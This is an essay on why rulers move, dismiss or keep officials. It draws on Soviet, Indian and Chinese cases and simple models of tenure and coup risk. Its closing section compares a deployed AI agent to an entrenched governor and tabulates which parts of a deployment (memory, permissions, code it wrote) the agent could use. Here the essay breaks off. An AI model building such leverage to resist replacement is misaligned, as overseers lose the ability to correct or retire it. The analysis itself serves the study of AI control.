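After Brezhnev died in November 1982, his successors began to remove entrenched leaders. The largest scandal was in Uzbekistan, where Sharaf Rashidov had led the party since 1959. Farm chairmen there had been reporting more cotton than their farms grew, managers of processing plants had confirmed the false figures, and the state had paid for the missing cotton. The participants shared the money and used some of it to bribe inspectors and officials further along the chain.

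Moscow had kept a second secretary from outside the republic in Uzbekistan throughout Rashidov's rule, but that had not stopped the fraud. Rashidov died in October 1983, as investigators were beginning to make arrests. Moscow then dismissed large numbers of Uzbek officials and sent in replacements from other republics. It also chose a new Uzbek first secretary, Inamzhon Usmankhodzhaev, who supported the clean-up and later went to prison for corruption himself. The bribes had also gone to allies outside Uzbekistan, whom a reshuffle inside the republic could not have reached. In 1988 a court convicted Yuri Churbanov, Brezhnev's son-in-law and a former deputy interior minister, of taking some of these bribes.

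In Kazakhstan, Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership also replaced the local first secretary with an outsider. Dinmukhamed Kunaev, a Kazakh and an old ally of Brezhnev, had run the republic since 1964. On 16 December 1986 the Kazakh Central Committee accepted his retirement and elected Moscow's candidate, Gennady Kolbin. Kolbin was a Russian who had run the Ulyanovsk region and had never worked in Kazakhstan.

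The next day, crowds of mostly young Kazakhs protested in the main square of Alma-Ata, the republic's capital. Police and troops broke up the demonstrations by force. The number of people killed is still disputed.

Soviet officials blamed nationalists and suggested that Kunaev's supporters had organised the protest. Some of his clients had reason to fear Kolbin, who owed them nothing. But students outside Kunaev's network could also resent Moscow for choosing a Russian stranger to lead Kazakhstan. Kolbin's lack of local followers was an advantage of appointing an outsider, but it was also the main objection to him in Alma-Ata.

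Kolbin lasted two and a half years. Nursultan Nazarbayev, a Kazakh who had headed the republic's government under Kunaev, replaced him in June 1989 and stayed in power for almost thirty years.

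## When does a ruler gain by moving an official?

In Kazakhstan, Kunaev had 22 years to gather clients, while Kolbin had only two and a half to learn about the place. A ruler who moves officials has to choose a length of tenure between these extremes, and simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on.

### How long should a term be?

Suppose that a ruler loses an amount K to a new official's mistakes while the official learns the job. The ruler's expected loss from the official's disloyalty starts at zero and grows by c for every year the official stays. This is a made-up example, not a published theory, and its numbers don't describe any real state.

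If every official serves T years, the ruler loses K once per term, or K/T a year. The loss from disloyalty rises steadily from zero to cT a year by the end of the term, so it averages cT/2. The ruler's total loss per year is K/T + cT/2.

A longer term makes K/T smaller and cT/2 larger, and the total is lowest where the two are equal. The best term is therefore T = √(2K/c). If K is 9 and c is 2, the best term is three years.

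Now suppose that each official also loots 7 on his way out. A replacement then costs 16, and the best term rises to four years. If officials loot whenever they leave, looting is a reason to move them less often.

An official may also make himself harder to replace, for instance by keeping the tax records in his head. Suppose the cost of replacing him grows with the square of his term T, so that K = k + mT². The yearly cost becomes k/T + mT + cT/2, and the best term is √(k/(m + c/2)). If k is 9 and c is 2, raising m from 0 to 1.25 shortens the best term from three years to two.

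| Term | Yearly cost if a replacement costs 9 | If officials also loot 7 | If officials make themselves costlier to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.0 | 17.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 years | 6.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| 4 years | 6.3 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 6 years | 7.5 | 8.7 | 15.0 |

A ruler has reason to wait if the loss from replacing an official is high but constant, and reason to act early if that loss grows. But a ruler who looks only one year ahead does the opposite. After five years, keeping the official in the last column for another year means a loss of 11 from disloyalty, while replacing him means a loss of about 41. The ruler keeps him, and the gap is wider the next year. With these numbers, replacement never looks better to the ruler. If replacement always meant a loss of 9, he would move the official after five years.

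Under the formula, a one-year term is best only if c is twice K, which means that by the end of his first year the official is costing the ruler twice the price of a replacement per year. That is hard to believe of a Qing county magistrate, who had no army, so fear alone can hardly explain why so many magistrates left within a year.

### What a short stay does to incentives

The example treats looting as a fixed amount, but an official who expects to leave soon has more reason to loot. The economist Mancur Olson worked out the same logic for rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares "roving bandits", who take what they can and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down and takes a share every year as tax. People who expect roving bandits have little reason to produce anything. The stationary bandit profits when his subjects prosper, so he keeps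 order and provides other public goods.

This assumes that the bandit wants as much revenue as possible and expects to stay. If he expects to leave soon, he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield while he is there. Suppose an ox is worth ten coins and adds two coins a year to its owner's taxes. If the bandit stays for three years, he can collect six coins in tax or take the ox and sell it for ten. Leaving the ox alone earns him more only if he stays for more than five years.

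The argument only partly applies to appointed officials, because a ruler can punish an official after he leaves or refuse him his next post, while nobody can do this to a departing bandit. Still, observers have described officials who behaved much as Olson would predict, and Ottoman cavalrymen drew similar complaints.

In Mughal India, nobles collected a district's taxes for periods ranging from less than a year to about three years. The French traveller François Bernier imagined such a noble deciding to squeeze the land and "leave it, when commanded to quit, a dreary wilderness". Debs (2007), in *On Dictatorships*, quotes this passage but notes that historians disagree about how much harm the system did.

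Long tenure doesn't guarantee good government either. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's stationary bandit maximises profits like a business, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not. Debs points out that many recent dictators stayed in power for decades while their economies failed. He thinks some of them had reason to fear a delegate who made the economy grow.

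### Ministers who learn how to stage a coup

In the made-up example, the danger from an official grows a little every year. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, propose a theory in which a minister is harmless until he has enough contacts to stage a coup. His ability to stage one grows by a random amount each year he is in government, and the leader can see how large it is. Replacing a minister does the leader almost no harm, but a coup might kill him.

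A minister who has the means for a coup also needs a motive. Let L be the value of being leader, M the value of remaining a minister, and γ the chance that a coup would succeed. The minister prefers a coup if γL > M. New leaders are especially likely to fall, so a minister in a well-established government may decide that his present job is better than a risky one at the top. Francois and colleagues call the point when this happens his "safe date".

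The leader dismisses any minister who hasn't reached his safe date as soon as that minister has the means for a coup. He cannot wait until the minister wants to rebel, because a minister who will want to rebel next year knows that the leader will dismiss him before then, and so would rather rebel this year.

If the theory is right, a minister's risk of dismissal should rise during his first years and then drop. Francois and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cabinets of fifteen sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2004. In most countries, the risk rose by about half between a minister's first and fifth years, and in some of those it later fell. Leaders' own risk of losing power declined with time in office, from about 17 percent in the first year to half that for those who had lasted ten years.

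The rising risk of dismissal is unusual, because in most jobs people are less likely to be fired the longer they stay. If leaders were mainly weeding out incompetent ministers, dismissals should have been most common at the start. Leaders might instead have been giving each politician a turn to enrich himself. That would explain the rise, but not the later fall or why experienced leaders tended to appoint experienced ministers.

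That preference follows from another part of the theory. Suppose a leader with experience y appoints a minister with experience x. The ministry produces x to the power β, where β is between 0 and 1, and the leader's share of this is y/(x + y). A more experienced minister produces more but can bargain for a larger share. The leader's best choice is x = βy/(1 − β), so a more experienced leader does best with a more experienced minister.

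Francois and colleagues estimate that β is only 0.055, which would make the ideal minister about 6 percent as experienced as his leader. They calculate that leaders could typically have raised their cabinets' output by about 30 percent by appointing more productive ministers. But they had no data on what ministries produced, so this figure depends heavily on the theory.

Francois and colleagues also inferred ministers' ability to stage coups from the dismissals. They concluded that ministers needed less than two years to become dangerous in Mobutu's Zaire and about three in Cameroon. The dismissals are consistent with a fear of coups, but they can't independently show that this fear caused them.

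In this theory, a minister becomes dangerous through the contacts he accumulates throughout his time in government. Moving him to another ministry would not remove that danger, so the leader has to dismiss him.

### Moving a delegate because he did well

Debs describes a ruler who fears his delegates' reputations more than their contacts. Everyone knows the ruler is incompetent, but nobody, including the delegate, knows whether the delegate is any better. The delegate can find out by attempting a public project, such as a canal. A good delegate always succeeds, while a bad one succeeds only by luck. The population sees the result and decides whether to overthrow the ruler and install the delegate. Before it can do so, the ruler may replace the delegate with another unknown man.

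Suppose half of all delegates are good and always succeed, while the other half are bad and succeed half the time. A single failure then proves that a delegate is bad. After one successful canal, the chance that he is good rises from one half to two thirds, and after two it rises to four fifths.

What the ruler does depends on how costly a revolt would be for the population:

- If a revolt would cost too much even to install a delegate who is certainly good, the ruler encourages projects and replaces delegates who fail.
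- If the population would revolt after two successes but not after one, the ruler replaces a successful delegate before he can complete a second project. He keeps those who fail, because they are no threat.
- If a single success would start a revolt, the ruler threatens to replace anyone who attempts a project, and nobody builds anything.
- If a revolt is cheap enough, the population overthrows him without waiting for a canal.

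So rulers of middling strength have the strongest reason to move a delegate who does his job well. Their subjects go without canals as a result, although any delegate in the theory would build one if he were sure of keeping his post and had no hope of becoming ruler.

Debs finds that a ban on moving delegates would not help the population, because a ruler of middling strength who couldn't move a successful delegate would stop the delegate from attempting projects. This result depends on the ruler having only two options, giving the delegate full freedom or none. A real ruler might allow small projects or take the credit for large ones.

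Debs also considers a delegate who knows his own ability and can call for a revolt. If the ruler treats delegates badly enough, even an incompetent delegate will want to replace him. The population then has no reason to believe any delegate who claims that he would govern better. In this case, moving delegates around protects the ruler because it makes the delegates' lives worse.

### Officials a ruler cannot spare

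A ruler may also need a particular official too much to move him, as the Qing court needed Zeng Guofan against the Taiping rebels. Shih, Zhang and Liu analyse this kind of dependence in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*. They assume that the ruler and his lieutenant have different skills, and that only the lieutenant can handle some crises. He gains more resources and followers with each consecutive crisis he resolves, so his power grows with the number of crises rather than with time.

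After a few crises, the ruler can still be sure of defeating the lieutenant, but after a few more, the lieutenant can be sure of winning. In between, neither knows who is stronger, and both may attack. But Shih and colleagues find that a government can stay stable even when the lieutenant is strong enough to take over. The lieutenant may need the ruler's skills in the next crisis, and if the ruler knows this, the ruler has less reason to remove him. A credible promise of a comfortable retirement also makes conflict less likely, because the loser has less to fear.

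Another option is to appoint someone who will never be a serious rival. In Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, a preview of work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, rulers generally choose right-hand men who are neither very capable nor very incompetent. More capable rulers can risk more capable assistants. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his presidency on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist, while Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man. A ruler who appoints a mediocre official has less need to move him, but also gets less help from him in a crisis.

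### Do rulers who reshuffle last longer?

The theories of Francois and colleagues and of Debs both describe something closer to dismissal than to a reshuffle. Debs calls this "shuffling", but in his theory the ruler gives a displaced delegate nothing afterwards. Real rulers often give displaced officials another job. Of the 62 Soviet regional first secretaries replaced between 1965 and 1976, 59 received other posts.

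Baturo and Olar argue that officials who expect another job have less reason to turn on the ruler, while every dismissal shows the remaining officials that they may be next.

In August 1991, the head of the KGB and the Soviet prime minister learned that Mikhail Gorbachev was going to replace them, and joined an attempted coup. By contrast, Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, has usually moved his security chiefs to new posts. Of the eight men who headed the Belarusian KGB between 1994 and 2020, only one retired. The others became ambassadors, heads of state companies, secretaries of the Security Council or, in one case, defence minister. Almost no senior officials deserted Lukashenko during the mass protests of 2020.

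Baturo and Olar studied the cabinets of 402 autocrats in 109 countries. They estimate that a ruler's chance of leaving office in a given year rises from 6.5 to 23.5 percent as the share of ministers he dismissed the year before goes from its lowest to its highest. The chance falls from 12 to 4 percent as the share he reshuffled goes from its lowest to its highest.

These figures compare extremes, so a smaller change gives a better idea of what a ruler might gain. By the same estimates, a ruler with a 10 percent chance of leaving office would reduce that chance to about 9 percent by reshuffling another tenth of his cabinet. Dismissing another tenth would raise it to between 11 and 12 percent.

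The simple averages also suggest that avoiding dismissals matters more than reshuffling. Rulers who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18 percent of their ministers a year, compared with 32 percent for the others. The two groups reshuffled at nearly the same rate, 20 and 18 percent.

Higher dismissal rates also went with more coup attempts and lower income per person, as Baturo and Olar expected. Reshuffles had no clear relationship with either. This fits poorly with the idea that reshuffles keep officials from plotting together, because fewer plots should have meant fewer attempted coups. Reshuffles may instead prevent other kinds of desertion, or the rulers who use them may differ in ways the data do not capture.

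Among authoritarian regimes between 1968 and 2010, those with little turnover in the ruling group were generally more resilient. This seems at first to contradict Baturo and Olar's result, but the distinction between dismissals and reshuffles may also explain it. Turnover here means people entering and leaving the group, so a ruler who moves the same twenty men between twenty posts can reshuffle often and still have low turnover.

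A reshuffle is sometimes hard to tell from a dismissal. In 1977 Mobutu had his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, arrested. A court condemned Nguza to death, but Mobutu released him in 1978 and made him foreign minister again in 1979. Under Baturo and Olar's main measure, his removal counts as a reshuffle because he returned to the cabinet.

This way of counting could also exaggerate the benefit of reshuffles, since a ruler who lasts longer has more time to bring people back. Baturo and Olar therefore repeated the analysis with every such departure counted as a dismissal, and their main results did not change.

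The same researchers also studied politburos, the small committees at the top of communist parties, between 1917 and 1991. Dismissals were again associated with a leader's departure. But the data included only 34 changes of leader and 25 officials the researchers could count as reshuffled, too few to tell whether reshuffles helped leaders.

### Secure rulers may need fewer dismissals

A ruler who dismisses few officials may survive because they trust him, or he may dismiss few because nobody threatens him. The theory of Francois and colleagues implies the second explanation, since a leader stops dismissing ministers once they would rather keep their jobs than risk a coup. Low dismissal rates would then reflect security the leader already had.

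Failed coups create a similar problem. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, re-examined a study which found that failed coups cause autocrats to remove ministers, especially those in high or strategic posts. A ruler who has survived a coup has enemies, so he may fall soon whether or not he dismisses anyone. But Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find that dictators often increase their personal power rapidly after a failed coup. Dismissals after failed coups could therefore look more harmful or more useful to the ruler than they really are.

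Baturo and Olar found that after a failed coup, dismissals no longer made a ruler more likely to leave office, while reshuffles seemed to help him even more than usual. They found no clear difference in most respects between how strong leaders, such as founders of nations and heads of revolutionary governments, and other rulers managed their officials, although rulers with narrower, more exclusive groups of supporters dismissed fewer people.

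Another of their checks is less informative. They found that neither dismissals nor reshuffles predicted a ruler's death from natural causes, and took this as evidence that hidden differences between rulers did not explain their results. But a ruler's chance of dying naturally in a given year depends mostly on his age and health. The check could rule out that healthier rulers reshuffle more, but it could hardly detect whether some rulers were politically safer to begin with.

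Yearly rates also don't show when a ruler makes changes. Corda (2023), in *For things to remain the same, how many things have to change?*, compares Ethiopia and Zimbabwe after changes of leader and concludes that the timing and order of changes among senior officials affected how stable the new leaders were. A new leader may face more danger if he removes his predecessor's allies before he has enough of his own than if he waits. Gorbachev had few supporters ready to replace the officials he dismissed.

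Mobutu transferred regional commissioners yearly until 1970, then about every three years. In the made-up example, a ruler would lengthen terms if he expected disloyalty to grow more slowly, so Mobutu may have moved his commissioners less often because he already felt safe. But his government also acknowledged that frequent transfers had "grave consequences" for the territorial service, and he may instead have wanted commissioners who knew their regions.

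## Do officials govern better away from home?

A ruler who wants officials with local knowledge can leave them in their posts longer or appoint natives. Qing counties had no native magistrates to compare with outsiders, but the comparison is possible in modern India, where the elite civil service, the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), posts some new officers to their home states and others to other states.

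An official can govern "better" in at least three ways: taking fewer bribes, providing better public services, or following the central government's wishes more closely. He can do one of these without the others. Suppose the central government wants a road in his district, but he spends the money on a school and takes a bribe from the builder. He has improved public services, but he has also been corrupt and disobeyed the central government.

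### How India decides who serves at home

The Indian Administrative Service had about 3,600 officers in 2014, who held the top administrative posts in the state and central governments. In 2015, 465,882 people took the entrance examination for 120 places. Each new officer joins the staff of one state for life, with rare exceptions for those who marry another officer. Officers move often within that state, and half of all postings last 14 months or less.

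Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020), in *Organization of the State*, studied officers who entered the service between 1975 and 2005. For most of that period, the government assigned them in three steps:

1. Each new officer said whether he wanted to serve in his home state. Almost everyone did, including 87 of the 89 recruits in 2006.
2. The government listed the vacancies in each state. It reserved one in three for "insiders" from that state, and also divided the vacancies among caste categories.
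3. It filled each insider vacancy with someone from the right state and caste category. If several people qualified, the one with the highest examination rank got the post, and the others usually went elsewhere.

Officers who served at home therefore tended to have better examination results. If they also governed better, that might only be because they were more capable to begin with.

To get around this, the researchers used the fact that an official's posting depended partly on who else happened to pass that year. Suppose a man from Gujarat is the only person from his state and caste category to pass. If there is a suitable vacancy in Gujarat, he is assigned there. If two people from the same group had also passed with higher marks, he would probably have gone to another state, though he would have been just as able.

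Such lone candidates were 23 percentage points more likely to serve at home than officers from the same state and category who entered in years with more candidates. On average, 28 percent of officers served at home. The lone candidates resembled the others in examination results, age, education and previous jobs, although a larger share of them were women.

### What the raters thought of home officers

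In 2012 and 2013, interviewers asked 831 people to rate officers they knew or knew about from 1 to 5 on effectiveness, honesty, resistance to improper political pressure, concern for the poor, and overall performance. The raters were civil servants, state politicians, and senior people in business, the media and non-governmental organisations. In the version published in 2023, the ratings cover 1,471 officers, all with at least eight years of service in one of 14 large states.

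In a simple comparison, home officers and outsiders were equally effective. But after the researchers used the lone candidates to correct for ability, home officers scored 0.28 points lower than outsiders; the average score was 3.73. This difference is about half the gap between officers who were under suspension and those who were not. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.55 points.

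Home officers also scored lower on the other four measures. The largest gap, 0.48 points, was in their ability to resist improper political pressure. A politician who wants a favour may find it easier to approach an officer whose family he knows.

These scores are opinions, and raters may assume that an officer helps his friends when he serves at home. When Xu and colleagues compared only scores given by the same rater, the gap between lone candidates and others shrank by about a quarter but did not disappear. This comparison accounts for some raters being harsher than others, but not for a prejudice they all share. Raters showed no sign of judging home officers more harshly for having been suspended, which is some evidence against such a prejudice.

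Suspensions are a more objective measure, since most involve corruption scandals. In 2012, lone candidates were 3.1 percentage points more likely than others to be under suspension. But only about 21 officers (1.1 percent) were suspended that year, and the result is statistically weak. In the records for 1980–2019, there was no difference on average. State politicians may also suspend officers for supporting their opponents, and home officers are more likely to have local political ties.

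### Why the harm was greater in corrupt states

The results varied widely between states. Home officers did worst in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, while in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala they did about as well as outsiders or better.

Xu and colleagues compared these results with a 2005 index of corruption in each state. The table shows the gap between lone candidates and other officers on a combined score for all five measures. The gap is in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread.

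| Corruption in the state | Lone candidates' score compared with others |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.04 higher |
| Average | 0.11 lower |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.25 lower |

The effect of serving at home must be larger than these figures, because being a lone candidate changed where only some officers served.

Suspensions followed the same pattern. In more corrupt states, lone candidates were more likely to be suspended than others. Each additional standard deviation of corruption increased the difference in annual risk by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 0.8 percent.

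A likely reason is that an officer can use the same acquaintances for honest or corrupt purposes. A cousin in the building trade can tell him which contractor does poor work, or pass on a bribe from that contractor. An outsider would need time to find someone he trusted enough to do either. Where bribery is common and politicians can easily bend the rules, the corrupt use is worth more and carries less risk.

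In the more corrupt states, home officers also did worse when more of the officers who joined with them were natives too. This would fit natives protecting one another, as members of Soviet family circles did, but the result is only weakly significant.

The gap did not close over a career, even though outsiders eventually make friends. In the more corrupt states, it was widest among officers with more than thirty years of service. Childhood and family ties may be stronger than those an outsider can form later, or senior posts may offer more chances for misuse.

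Fourteen states are too few to prove that corruption itself made the difference, because corrupt states differ from others in many other ways. Controlling for each state's level of human development hardly changed the result.

### The case for local officers

Indian officials have long disagreed about whether officers govern better in their home areas. Some officers serving away from home recalled a local man who asked them to decide a case because he felt too entangled in family and other obligations to be objective. But in Bihar, one person complained that officers from southern India "steal everything and take it back to Chennai". Bhavnani and Lee (2017), in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, report both views and then test whether local or outside officers provided more public services.

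The study used the service records of 4,793 IAS officers to count how many had served in each district, for about 300 districts, in the decades before the 1991 and 2001 censuses. It classed officers as local if they came from the same state as the district, even if they came from a different district. The main outcome was the share of villages with a high school, since district administrations built and ran most of these schools.

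Senior officers can lobby for the districts they want, so Bhavnani and Lee relied on officers in their first five years, whom states often assign by simple rules. In 2013, for example, Andhra Pradesh matched almost all its new officers, in alphabetical order, with a numbered list of districts. Most of the posting orders Bhavnani and Lee found date from after the study period, so they had to assume that earlier practice was similar. The share of locals among a district's early-career officers was not related to its earlier number of schools or to the other characteristics they checked.

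Raising the share of local officers by 27 percentage points increased the share of villages with high schools by 0.6 points, from an average of 13 percent. In a typical district, this meant about eight more high schools over ten years. Local officers also increased the number of villages with health centres, but not the number with telephones, which district officers did not control.

The benefit appeared only where many people could read or newspapers were widely available. In districts where less than 20 percent of people could read in 1971, local officers had no clear effect on high schools. Bhavnani and Lee's explanation is that when voters learn from a newspaper that a school has not opened, they threaten to vote out the politicians responsible, who then threaten to transfer the officer. A native may care more about his state than an outsider does, but without public scrutiny, the local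 elite can persuade him to serve its interests.

The results are better evidence that native officers built more schools than that local knowledge was the reason. If speaking the local language explained the effect, it should have shrunk when the researchers accounted for which officers spoke it, but it did not. Political connections did not explain the effect either. Other kinds of local knowledge may have mattered, but the officers' commitment to their home state could also explain it.

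Better evidence for local knowledge comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where city chiefs helped the state collect more tax because they knew whom to target. *Bureaucracy* (Xu, Deserranno and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on civil servants, describes this case and others on both sides. During the 1918 pandemic in India, local administrators provided more disaster relief, and fewer people died. In Uganda, by contrast, people delivering public services favoured those they already knew. In Italy, towns managed their revenue better when the state assigned them an auditor at random than when the mayor nominated one.

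### How the Indian findings fit together

The two Indian studies measured different things, which may explain their seemingly conflicting results on whether natives make better officers. A rater who knows that an officer takes commissions may give him a low score even though he builds many schools. A census counts the villages with schools but doesn't measure what the schools cost or how well they teach.

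The two studies also observed officers at different career stages. Bhavnani and Lee's result depends mainly on officers in their first five years, who work in the districts. Xu and colleagues studied officers with at least eight years of service and found the largest gap among the most senior, who run state departments. An officer might therefore do a great deal for rural schools at 28 and still become too close to the state's politicians by 58.

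In both studies, home ties did more good, or less harm, where officials had less freedom to misuse them. But the studies do not identify the same cause. If literacy were the cause, the human development measure used by Xu and colleagues, which includes education, should have explained some of the difference between states, but it explained very little. This may be because state averages hide large differences between districts, or because literacy matters more for building schools than for an officer's reputation.

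The economists Lakshmi Iyer and Anandi Mani studied transfers rather than home service. Bhavnani and Lee report that Iyer and Mani found IAS officers stayed in a post for 16 months on average, and only 56 percent of district officers stayed more than a year. Officers and journalists often complain that such frequent transfers harm the public, but Iyer and Mani found no effect on public goods.

This is consistent with both of the other studies. Moving between districts of Gujarat doesn't change whether an officer is a native of the state, so the number of schools could depend on where officers come from but not on how often they move. The harm from short postings may also be hard to detect when nearly everyone has them. A school takes years to plan and build, so it may not matter much whether an officer stays 12 months or 20, and comparing the two would not show what an officer could achieve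 in five years.

Transfers may even help local officers do good. In Bhavnani and Lee's chain of accountability, politicians control officers mainly by threatening to move them. These transfers are reshuffles rather than scheduled rotation, and a politician can also threaten to move an officer who refuses to do something illegal.

### Avoidance and rotation in China today

The Chinese Communist Party also limits home service. Qian and Tang, in *Campaign-style Personnel Management*, summarise its rules for officials in leadership posts, citing regulations the party issued in 2019:

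- **Avoidance (*huibi*):** an official normally may not lead the township, county or prefecture where he was born or grew up.
- **Exchange, or rotation (*jiaoliu*):** he must move to a post in another locality after a certain period.

The party secretaries and mayors of prefecture-level cities, which rank between the county and the province, usually stay less than five years on average.

The ban covers a much smaller area than the Qing ban, which kept officials from serving anywhere in their home province. Studies of Shanxi and Yunnan in the early 2000s found that no county leader came from the county he led, but all came from the surrounding prefecture. Such a leader would speak the local dialect and might have relatives nearby.

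Many provincial leaders serve in their home provinces. Qian and Tang cite a share of 41.8 percent for 1990–2013, while Bhavnani and Lee cite another study that puts it at 18 percent. The two figures may cover different posts.

The central leadership in Beijing appoints each province's party secretary, its most powerful official, for a five-year term and often moves him to another province afterwards. In 1991 the head of the party's personnel department said that a main reason for rotation was to break up local networks. For lower posts, the officials one level above usually decide who is appointed, and few people move between provinces. An ambitious official can therefore spend most of his career in one province and owe each promotion to someone there.

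### Party secretaries who rose in their own provinces

In *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism* (2015), Persson and Zhuravskaya asked whether a provincial party secretary's career path affects how they govern. They collected the career histories of 160 people who held the post between 1980 and 2005. They classified a secretary as "local" if he or she had risen from a low to a high position within the province they later led, regardless of birthplace.

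Beijing might send outsiders to provinces that already have problems, which would make outsiders look worse than they are. To avoid this bias, the researchers used the careers of China's top leaders. A new party general secretary wants people he trusts in the provinces, and he is more likely to know local officials where he once worked. But he has reason to wait until a sitting provincial secretary's term ends. Jiang Zemin, who had worked in Jilin, became general secretary in 1989, when Jilin's party secretary was still early in his term. Jilin was therefore more likely to get a local secretary from 1993, for reasons that had little to do with conditions there.

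The table compares provinces under local secretaries with those under outsiders. Social services here means education, health care, culture and science.

| Outcome under a local secretary | Simple comparison | Estimate based on general secretaries' careers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget spent on social services | 1 point higher | 3.5 points higher |
| Primary school teachers | 1.7% more | 9% more |
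| Construction output | 7.7% lower | 32% lower |
| Fees collected outside the official budget | 6.6% lower | 51.5% lower |

The second set of estimates depends on only seven provinces. When the researchers made the simple comparison in those provinces alone, the gaps in construction and fees grew to about 20 and 18 percent, so the larger estimates may partly reflect unusual provinces. They also depend on the assumption that a general secretary helps his former provinces only through his choice of party secretary. The researchers found no sign that he gave those provinces more money or political influence, but he could have favoured them in unmeasured ways.

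These choices hurt local secretaries' careers. Beijing tended to promote provincial leaders who built more, but did not reward spending on schools or health care. It also promoted locals less often than outsiders.

Persson and Zhuravskaya doubt that local knowledge explains the difference, because the gap did not narrow over time, as it should have if outsiders governed more like locals once they learned about the province. Affection for a home province does not explain it well either, because secretaries who had been born or educated in the province did not behave like those who had made their careers there.

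They think instead that local secretaries were returning favors to the lower-level officials who had helped them rise, and who used public schools and hospitals themselves. These officials could also help the secretaries later. After a demotion, 56 percent of local secretaries found a lower post in the same province, compared with 44 percent of outsiders. But there were only 61 demotions, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

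If this explanation is right, a ban based on birthplace misses many important ties. Locals held 35 percent of the party secretary posts, while those the study counted as natives by birth or education held 12 percent. An official can arrive in a province as a stranger at 30 and have a large local following by the time he leads it at 55. Rotation could prevent this only if it began early in his career.

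### Sending outsiders after a purge

In late 2012 the new general secretary, Xi Jinping, began a campaign against corruption. It also put pressure on provincial party secretaries, who appoint city leaders. In 2014 Shanxi's secretary, Yuan Chunqing, lost his post for failing to control corruption among his subordinates.

Qian and Tang examined 551 changes of party secretary in 287 cities between 2013 and 2020. In 40 of them, the previous secretary had lost office over corruption. About a third of all new secretaries came from the city's own leadership, but such appointments were 27 percentage points less likely after a corruption case. Replacements for corrupt secretaries had worked in the city for less than six months on average, compared with almost two years for other new secretaries.

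Qian and Tang found that provincial leaders' preference for outsiders was strongest in less important cities, where the province had less control, and almost disappeared in provincial capitals and other major cities. Nor did they find a stronger preference when provincial leaders had appointed the fallen secretary themselves. These findings count against the explanation that provincial leaders chose outsiders to show Beijing they were serious about corruption, because they would have had the most reason to do so in prominent cities or after the fall of their own appointees. A shortage of local candidates was not a good explanation either, because other senior city leaders were also removed in only eight of the 40 cases.

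The researchers conclude that provincial leaders wanted to regain control. Their evidence supports this, but the 40 cases include few examples of each kind of city, so the other motives may also have played a part.

Huang Lixin, an official from Jiangsu, became known as a "professional firefighter". She took over the city of Wuxi in 2011 and Nanjing in 2015, each time succeeding a corrupt official. Both cities are in Jiangsu, so a provincial leader could find someone who knew the province but had no ties to the city.

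The preference for outsiders did not last. Later secretaries of the same cities had local ties as strong as those of secretaries appointed before the purge. Provincial leaders seem to have used outsiders for a particular task and then returned to candidates who knew the city. The outsiders stayed 3.1 years on average, compared with 2.5 for other secretaries, perhaps because they needed time to find out who had worked with the fallen leader.

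### Corruption, public services and loyalty

None of these studies measured all three kinds of good government directly.

| Study | Corruption | Public services | Loyalty to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ratings of honesty, suspensions | Ratings of effectiveness and concern for the poor | Not measured |
| Bhavnani and Lee | Not measured | Villages with high schools and health centres | Not measured |
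| Persson and Zhuravskaya | Fees outside the budget | Social spending, teachers, construction | Whether policies matched what Beijing rewarded |
| Qian and Tang | Only the predecessor's | Not measured | Not measured |

The evidence on public services is the most direct, and it mostly favours officials with local ties. In India's more corrupt states, native officials were rated worse on corruption than outsiders. The Chinese figures favour locals, since local secretaries collected fewer of the fees that officials often extracted from businesses. But those fees could also pay for public services, so a province that collected more of them was not necessarily more corrupt. Qian and Tang recorded whom provincial leaders appointed after a scandal, but not whether the newcomers took fewer bribes than natives would have.

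Rulers have cared most about loyalty, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. An Indian officer who resists political pressure is mostly showing independence from politicians in his own state, which is different from obedience to the central government. Persson and Zhuravskaya come closer to measuring loyalty, because they show local secretaries departing from the policies that Beijing rewarded. But spending on teachers instead of roads is far less serious than preparing a revolt. Chinese emperors had to worry about men like Zeng Guofan, who raised an army in his home province, and none of these four studies covers officials with their own armies.

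## What makes an AI system hard to remove from its post?

Like a governor, a deployed AI system can become harder to replace the longer it stays in place. But a governor holds most of his power base himself, while the parts of an AI deployment are split between the client (the organisation that runs the deployment) and the provider (the company that trained the model and usually runs it on its own computers). The AI agent can reach only some of these parts.

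### What grows while a model is in use

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to settle car claims. The agent reads each claim, checks the customer's policy, and either pays the claim or refers it to an employee. After two years, some parts of this deployment will have grown and others will not have changed.

| Part | Does it grow with use? | Who usually holds it | Can the AI agent use it? |
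|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually not | Provider | Yes, but so can every other copy |
| Stored memory | Yes | Provider or client | Yes |
| Logs | Yes | Provider, client or both | Only if the client gives it access |
| Instructions | Yes, as staff revise them | Client | It follows them, but usually cannot change them |
| Connections and permissions | Yes, as the client adds them | Client | Yes |
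| Code and records the agent wrote | Yes | Client | Yes, while it has access |
| Staff skills | No, they fade | Client's employees | No |

An AI agent's weights usually stay fixed, so an agent that has settled 50,000 claims is no better trained than a copy the company started this morning. A client can pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the client's own examples, but normally cannot take the fine-tuned model to another provider. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), when OpenAI retires a model, fine-tuned versions of it stop working on the same day.

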